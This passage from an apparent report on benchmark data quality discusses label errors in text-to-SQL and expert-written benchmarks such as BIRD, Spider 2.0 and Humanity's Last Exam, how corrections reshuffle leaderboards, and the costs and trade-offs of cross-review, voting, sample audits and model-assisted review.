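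The agent may also miss the same things as the people who wrote the items or the systems the benchmark is supposed to test. There is some evidence of this for the tested systems, though it is indirect. Several BIRD queries count rows when they should count distinct values. If a channel appears in two rows because it broadcasts in two regions, `COUNT(name)` counts it twice, so the query needs `COUNT(DISTINCT name)`. When the researchers added the missing `DISTINCT`, the system OpenSearch-SQL lost four points out of 100 because it had left the word out in the same places as the annotators. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, lost two points for the same reason.

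SFT CodeS-15B was trained on a lot of text-to-SQL data, so it may have learned from annotators to omit `DISTINCT`. A third system, CHESS, included `DISTINCT` in five items where the annotators forgot it, and lost points for that. A result from the audit *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (2024) fits this explanation. On corrected BIRD queries, plain models without examples or special instructions did better than the leading prompting methods of the time. Researchers who tune a method to score higher on a faulty benchmark will keep any changes that reproduce its faults.

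If the reviewer and a tested system run on similar models, the reviewer may also approve queries because it would have written the same ones. Jin and colleagues revised each of the 100 items for up to three rounds until they and the agent agreed. They also ranked the systems using queries that only the agent had corrected, and again using queries that only people had corrected. The ranking from the agent's corrections was closer to the ranking on the fully corrected data, with a correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.59 for the human corrections. The researchers' explanation is that the agent tended to assume unclear questions had already been fixed. But the agent's reports had also guided the full correction, so some resemblance was to be expected.

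Researchers could test for shared errors directly by having agents built on different companies' models review the same items, then checking whether each agent favours systems that use its own model.

### What the errors did to the leaderboard

Jin and colleagues ran all 16 open-source systems on the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce, first on the original 100 items and then on the corrected ones. Twelve systems scored higher after the correction. The changes ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of 19, and the order changed a great deal:

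| System | Rank on original items | Rank on corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 of the items it gained, the researchers had corrected only the gold query. In 11 of those, CHESS's original query was already right because it matched the corrected one.

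Many of the systems had similar scores. OpenSearch-SQL fell nine places, from second to eleventh, when its score dropped only from 71% to 69% while others gained. On the corrected items, 12 points separated first place from eleventh. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of four or five points, so a different sample could easily have produced a different order.

The scores also moved for reasons other than the corrections. The changes Jin and colleagues list for CHESS would have raised its score to 84%, but it rose only to 81%. Those for OpenSearch-SQL would have lowered its score to 67%, but it fell only to 69%. Presumably the systems wrote different queries on the second run, or the added database rows affected items that nobody had corrected. These differences of two or three points are enough to move a system several places in the ranking.

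The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.32. With 16 systems, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the audit doesn't prove that BIRD's leaderboard is nearly random, and the corrected ranking isn't definitive either. But the gain for CHESS is too large to dismiss and would matter to a company choosing a system.

### How the benchmarks' makers responded

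Two months before Jin and colleagues published the audit, the BIRD team (2025) released a revised development set in response to a year of error reports, including some from Arcwise. Five PhD researchers led the review, with help from master's students and from engineers with more than ten years' experience. They went through every item and revised questions, hints and queries. The team wrote that ambiguity "remains an inherent feature of natural language", and they plan to add a version of the test where systems can ask the user what a question means.

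That is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since real users do ask vague questions, and a system that asks for clarification is more useful than one that guesses. But if an item has only one gold answer, a system that chooses another reasonable reading still loses a point.

The example item in the team's release notes has this problem. The question asks for four facts about a school: whether it is a charter school, which grades it serves, how good its test scores are and how far its free-meal rate is from the county average. The gold query returns ten columns, including the county's name and the number of pupils. BIRD compares complete results, so it would mark a system wrong for returning exactly the four facts. Several people presumably looked at this item before choosing it, though one example doesn't show the average quality of the revised set.

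XLANG Lab replaced the gold queries in Spider 2.0 in October 2025, after Jin and colleagues had taken the copy they audited. The lab reports on its website, *Spider 2.0*, that it fixed the scoring program and updated the affected results. The best system on the site's leaderboard scores 90.3%. A system that answered correctly could not score that high if more than half the gold answers were still wrong. Either the lab has fixed most of the errors, or many of them don't affect the score, or the leading systems have adapted to the gold answers, which have been public since December 2024. A new audit of the current version could distinguish between these explanations.

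Some gold answers in Spider 2.0 are correct when written but become wrong later, because a number of the benchmark's tables change daily. If the channel database updated its viewing figures every night, a stored answer would soon be out of date even though the gold query was correct. According to Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* (2026), such changes are the largest source of mismatches between stored answers and fresh results. The company sells AI systems, so an independent check would be welcome. Reviewing an answer when it is written cannot prevent this kind of error, but the organisers could prevent it by keeping a fixed copy of the data.

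### Questions that experts wrote

A natural response to these results is to hire better annotators. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Contributors could win part of a $500,000 prize pool and become co-authors of the paper.

A question went to review only if several leading AI models answered it incorrectly. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews, and the writers revised it. In a second round, the organisers and selected reviewers decided which questions to accept. After publication, the organisers also invited the public to report errors. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, so they could skip this check for questions that take an expert hours.

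The test against AI models probably raised the error rate. If a question's gold answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes as difficult. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. If, hypothetically, 5% of the attempts had a wrong gold answer and all of these passed, there would be about 3,500 of them, or about 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers. Some attempts were probably repeated versions of the same question, but any project that keeps only the questions that models fail will collect wrong answers in this way.

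Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, which helped to identify gold answers that they could not reproduce. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs independently, and a third group made the final decision. They sorted the questions into three sets:

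- 668 questions were acceptable as they stood.
- 1,143 needed a correction, which they made.
- 689 remained uncertain, often because nobody available had the right expertise or because the answer depended on unstated assumptions.

The share of faulty questions is probably lower than 73%, because many corrections concern only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and an uncertain question may be good. Zhai and colleagues' results allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on questions where they had changed the wording or the answer, and by 10 points over all the text-only questions. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The results for most of the other models give nearly the same figure.

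About a quarter of the questions therefore needed a change that affected scoring, even though experts had written and reviewed them. This rate is lower than BIRD's, but the two audits used different definitions, and the 689 uncertain questions could raise it.

The models also did better on the corrected questions than on the others. Grok 4.1 correctly answered 43% of the corrected questions and about 24% of the unchanged ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 52% and about 40%. One likely reason is that many of the corrected questions had never been very hard and had passed the difficulty test only because their gold answers were wrong. The models' attempts may also have influenced the corrections. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, which were among those tested, but the experts made the final decisions, and Qwen's models gained no more than the others.

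GPQA, an older set of difficult science questions, used a process closer to cross-review. An expert wrote a question, a second expert tried to answer it and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the revised version. Trying to answer a question is a more demanding check than reading its answer, and it reduces anchoring. But when an expert disagrees with the gold answer, this check can't show which of them is wrong, and few people can work that out for questions at this level.

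### Auditing a sample before release

Organisers can audit their own benchmarks by checking a random sample of finished items and publishing the error rate. But in the dataset papers that Klie and colleagues examined, these samples tended to be too small for sound conclusions. If a reviewer finds that two of 50 items are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be between about 1% and 14%. If 20 of 500 items are wrong, the estimate is still 4%, but the range narrows to about 3% to 6%.

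Klie and colleagues also collected error estimates for well-known datasets. These range from about 6% for CoNLL-2003, where annotators label names in news text, to as much as 30% for GoEmotions, where they label feelings in online comments. BIRD and Spider 2.0 have higher rates, which is unsurprising because writing a correct database query is much harder than labelling a name.

A larger sample reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't reveal shared errors. A more informative check of SeSQL would give the same 500 questions to two groups who had not worked on the dataset, such as database engineers from two different companies. Each group would search for errors without seeing the other's list, and the overlap between the lists would give a rough lower limit on the number of errors that remain.

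## What review costs and what else the money could buy

SeSQL's annotators earned 106,000 RMB for 27,012 question-query pairs, or about 3.9 RMB a pair (just under 60 US cents at the time). Huang and colleagues report average pay of 25 RMB an hour for the students and 35 for the seniors, so each pair took between 6.7 and 9.4 minutes of work on average across all steps, including writing, checking and settling disputes.

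They don't report how much of the time was spent on checking. If it was a quarter, checking cost about 1 RMB a pair, and the same money would have bought about 36,000 pairs without it. But few projects would skip checking entirely. CHASE's researchers also reviewed every session, though at a later stage, so the extra cost of cross-review is the difference in cost between the two kinds of review, which nobody has measured.

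### Reading and waiting

When a different annotator writes each question in a session, each one has to read the earlier questions, which a single writer would remember. In a session of five questions, the five annotators read none, one, two, three and four earlier questions, or ten in total. In a session of ten questions, they read 45. If reading each question takes 15 seconds, this adds half a minute per question to the short session and just over a minute to the long one. A fixed pair, with one person writing and the other reviewing, would avoid most of this extra reading.

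Two people can't extend the same session at once, because each needs the previous person's query. SeSQL's 34 annotators worked three to five hours a week on average, judging by their total pay. If three days passed before each new person added a query, an average-length session would take nearly three weeks. The project finished about 28 sessions a day, so around 530 would have been open at any time.

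A large project can tolerate the wait because annotators always have another session to work on. Waiting is a bigger problem in a pilot study or close to a deadline, and it also delays feedback. At SeSQL's average pace, Mei would write another 13 questions in three days before finding out that she had confused "more than" with "at least".

### Why peers cost more than experts

The trial by Nangia and colleagues is better for comparing costs because it ran four methods side by side. Each question cost $1.75 in the baseline group and $2 in the group that also wrote explanations. Questions written with expert feedback cost $3.76 each, or $4.23 including the experts' time. Peer feedback was the most expensive method at $5 per question, but it did not produce clearly harder questions than the baseline.

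The difference is the cost of training, since these figures treat the practice questions as discarded. Pay for the tutorial and practice rounds came to about $120 for each writer who qualified for the final round. In the peer group, scoring added $85 per writer because five paid workers scored every question. The experts spent about 30 minutes per writer scoring a sample of at least four questions. Their hourly rate was higher, but they made far fewer judgments.

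After training, a question cost $1.75 in both groups, so the average cost falls as the dataset grows. The trial's figures imply fixed costs of about $3,900 for expert feedback and $5,200 for peer feedback. If the same writers continued, the cost per question would be:

| Questions | Expert feedback | Peer feedback |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,600, as in the trial | $4.23 | $5.00 |
| 5,000 | $2.53 | $2.79 |
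| 20,000 | $1.95 | $2.01 |

For 20,000 questions, though, about 30 writers would each have to produce nearly 670, and their habits would make the benchmark's scores less precise. In SeSQL's cross-review, by contrast, someone checks every question, so the review cost per question stays about the same as the dataset grows.

### More items or more labels

Organisers with a fixed labelling budget can buy one label for each of many items, or several labels for each of fewer items and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied this choice for organisers who want to find out which of two systems is more accurate on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a comment is toxic.

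Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better system if the budget is large enough. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of budget, accuracy and error rate by computer, and one label per item consistently did best.

For example, suppose one system is right 80% of the time and another 75%, each label has an 80% chance of being right, and all the errors are independent. A budget of 1,500 labels then gives these results:

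| | 1,500 items, one label each | 500 items, three labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers that are right | 80% | 89.6% |
| Better system's expected score | 68% | 73.8% |
| Weaker system's expected score | 65% | 69.8% |
| Expected gap | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Chance that the better system scores higher | 97% | 93% |

Wrong labels shrink the gap between the systems, and voting restores part of it. If *q* is the chance that a single label is right, a vote among three people enlarges the expected gap by this factor:

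1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The factor is 1.32 in the example and can never exceed 1.5. Tripling the number of items reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items always help more than the vote.

Dorner and Hardt name several exceptions, including when organisers need to know a system's accuracy rather than its rank. Both designs in the table underestimate the better system's true accuracy of 80%, the single labels by 12 points and the votes by six. The underestimate matters most when systems are nearly perfect, because wrong gold answers can then outnumber the systems' own mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) revised items from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong gold answers, and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school maths problems.

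Another exception is when somebody must be paid to write the items. In Nangia and colleagues' trial, a second person's answer to a question cost about 38 cents, compared with $1.75 for writing the question. A budget of $3,500 would buy 2,000 questions with only the writer's answer, or 1,400 with two further answers each. Voting therefore reduces the number of items by 30% instead of two thirds. By the same reasoning as before, voting is the better use of the money if fewer than about 89% of single answers are right. This is a rough guide, because the trial's questions had four options. In text-to-SQL, a second person who writes the query again may need almost as long as the first, which favours buying more items instead.

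Organisers could also buy two labels per item and a third only when those two disagree. Dorner and Hardt think this might make repeated labelling more competitive, but they didn't analyse it.

### Mistakes that voting cannot fix

In the example, every item had the same 80% chance of a correct label. Suppose instead that all annotators get the same 80% of items right and the same 20% wrong, perhaps because a column has a misleading description. Average accuracy is still 80%, but three annotators now agree on every item, so voting corrects no errors. With only 500 items, the chance of picking the better system falls to about 86%.

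More items won't correct these errors either. The two systems still score 68% and 65%, whether there are 1,500 items or 150,000.

Extra items can make a wrong ranking look more certain. Suppose only the better of two systems is right on 10% of the items, and only the weaker one is right on 5%. If the gold answer matches the weaker system's wrong answer on 30% of the first group, and is always correct on the second, the better system gains seven points from these items and the weaker one eight. The weaker system then comes out ahead about 83% of the time with 1,500 items, and more than 99% of the time with 15,000.

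Dorner and Hardt's theorem assumes that label errors don't favour the weaker system. That assumption is doubtful for text-to-SQL, since Jin and colleagues found systems that gained points by omitting `DISTINCT` in the same places as the annotators. If annotators make random slips, the money should usually go on more items, but if they share a misunderstanding, it should go to someone who knows the database or can fix the instructions. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to find unclear instructions and choose suitable annotators, and then buying single labels.

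### When there is no single right answer

Some judgments, such as how offensive a comment is, have no single correct answer. For these, collecting more ratings per item can be more useful than rating more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations based on real ratings that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reliable comparisons than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items.

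The best split between items and raters depends on what the benchmark measures. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran similar simulations for ratings in categories in *Forest vs Tree*. According to the summary in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), more items are generally better if a system only has to match the majority, while more raters per item, often more than ten, are better if it has to match the whole range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

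That number is optimistic for two reasons. First, the simulations compare systems that differ a lot. The main results of a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), come from changing 30% of the weaker system's responses at random, and two leading systems would rarely be that far apart. Second, the earlier simulations ignored that one person rates many items. Accounting for this in data where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments raised the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only a few budget sizes, so the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

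Most gold queries are either right or wrong, so this work applies mainly to other judgments about a session, such as whether a question sounds natural.

### Cheaper measures for particular faults

Cross-review is meant to make data both more varied and more correct. A project that has mainly one of these problems can often find something cheaper:

| Measure | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
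| A cap on items per writer | One person's influence on the whole benchmark | Wrong answers, and habits that all the writers share |
| Question types drawn at random | Variety within a session | Wrong answers |
| Review of a random sample | Knowledge of the error rate | Almost all errors outside the sample |
| Review of items that strong models answer differently | Wrong or ambiguous items | Errors that the models share |
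| Machine checks | Slips, such as a query that doesn't run | Misunderstandings that the machine shares |

Capping the number of items per writer costs money because more writers need training. In the earlier example of 5,000 items by 50 people, hiring another 50 at $120 each would cost $6,000. Doubling the number of items would cost $8,750 at the trial's price and add far fewer effective items. If the correlation between items by the same writer is 0.01 instead of 0.05, either option gives about 3,350 effective items, but recruiting is still cheaper.

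Drawing question types at random, as CHASE's tool did, costs almost nothing once someone has programmed it.

Reviewing a sample is also cheap. If SeSQL's seniors had spent ten minutes on each of 500 random items, the work would have cost about 2,900 RMB, less than 3% of the annotation budget. Huang and colleagues could then have published an estimated error rate, though it would have missed any errors the seniors shared. The review would have corrected errors only in the sample, which is about 2% of the dataset.

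### Reviewing what models get wrong

A review finds more errors per hour if it starts with items where strong models disagree with the gold answer. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Other researchers had already relabelled all 50,000 photographs in its validation set and found 11.1% of the original labels wrong. The last column follows from Guo's figures:

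| Photographs reviewed | Share of the set | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Those that one older model gets wrong | 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Those that four models all get wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% | about 40% |
| Those that 66 models all get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

The strictest selection is the most efficient, but it misses almost four fifths of the errors. Reviewing first the items that one model gets wrong finds nearly two thirds of the errors with a quarter of the work. The proportions would differ for SQL, where models may share more of the annotators' assumptions.

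Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* to save experts' time. On four physics benchmarks, physicists reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On the three benchmarks with questions from public sources, the physicists attributed only four of 152 cases to mistakes by the model. The rest were due to faulty questions, wrong gold answers or mistakes by the scoring program.

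Scoring mistakes were the most common problem on two of these benchmarks. In one case, the scoring program marked P/(3√6) wrong because the gold answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. Hiring more people to review the questions would not have fixed this, and improving the scoring program would have cost much less.

Reviewing only the questions that one model failed can also favour that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on two of the three public-source benchmarks before the review, but GPT-5.6-Sol led on all three afterwards. This may be partly because the physicists removed faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed but left in those that only its competitors had failed. They also never saw the questions where GPT-5.6-Sol had matched a wrong gold answer.

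Organisers can reduce this bias by using models from several companies and including items that the models got right. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, researchers selected 20 questions that all 21 models had answered correctly and the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) combines a sample of questions that at least one of two strong models failed with a random 10% of all the questions. The failed questions are a good place to look for errors, and the random ones give a fair estimate of how common errors are. In the random samples, reviewers found 3% of the machine-learning answers wrong and none of the finance answers.

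### What machines can check

Programs can cheaply confirm that a query runs and returns something, and that a value appears in the database. Language models can look for less obvious faults, but their record is mixed. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reviews evidence from BenchMarker, a tool by Balepur and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for detecting badly written items was 0.66 on AI benchmarks and only 0.39 on educational tests. When a language model rewrote faulty TruthfulQA items, BenchMarker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised items. Some of these may be false alarms too, and newer models are probably better at both tasks. Still, it seems safer to have a model report problems and a person fix them.

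A cheap machine check also saves less expert time than its price suggests. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how often to pay for a human rating when a machine rating is available, based on the two prices and how often the machine is wrong. SAR-Agent, for example, disagreed with the final audit about 81 of BIRD Mini-Dev's 498 items. If an expert check cost 20 times as much as the agent's, the cheapest way to estimate the benchmark's error rate would be to run the agent on every item and have experts check a random 31% to correct for its mistakes. This would cost only about 12% less than using experts alone to reach the same precision.

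Revising a machine's first draft may not save much time either. Riley and colleagues found time savings of 12% and 2%. If the same percentages applied to SeSQL's roughly eight minutes per pair, annotators would save between ten seconds and a minute on each, which hardly justifies the risk of anchoring unless the drafts also improve the result.

### When to bring in an expert

Organisers who can't afford an expert for every item have to decide when to use one. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) studied a project that labelled 22 persuasion techniques in internet memes. Two people labelled each meme separately, then agreed on joint labels with a third person, at a total cost of $2.06 per meme. Each week, an expert checked 100 finished memes and discussed the errors with the team.

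The discussions among annotators improved their agreement with the expert. Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) rose from 0.13–0.38 to 0.46–0.61. Annotators' agreement with each other did not reliably predict their agreement with the expert, so organisers can't use that cheap measure to decide when to bring in help.

The expert's feedback reduced wrongly applied labels more than missed ones. This suggests the feedback cleared up misunderstandings about definitions but did less to help annotators notice techniques.

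Bassi and colleagues then modelled when the expert should step in. If annotators make errors at a rate *p* and the expert finds and discusses *Z* errors, the model assumes that the rate falls to:

*p* / (1 + *bZ*)

The constant *b*, which the researchers set at 0.00046, describes how fast people learn. If the error rate is 80%, an expert who checks 362 labelling decisions finds about 290 errors, and the rate then drops to about 71%. The model assigns a cost of 5 units to each undetected error and 150 to each expert visit. With these costs, the best schedule comes to an estimated 4,716 units, 14% less than the 5,469 for the fixed schedule the project used.

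The researchers warn against taking this comparison literally because they didn't run the project both ways. The annotators' real error rate also rose sharply twice instead of falling steadily. The model's schedule shortens the gaps between visits as the annotators improve, which is odd because better annotators should need less supervision. CHASE's early check of each student's first 20 sessions is easier to justify.
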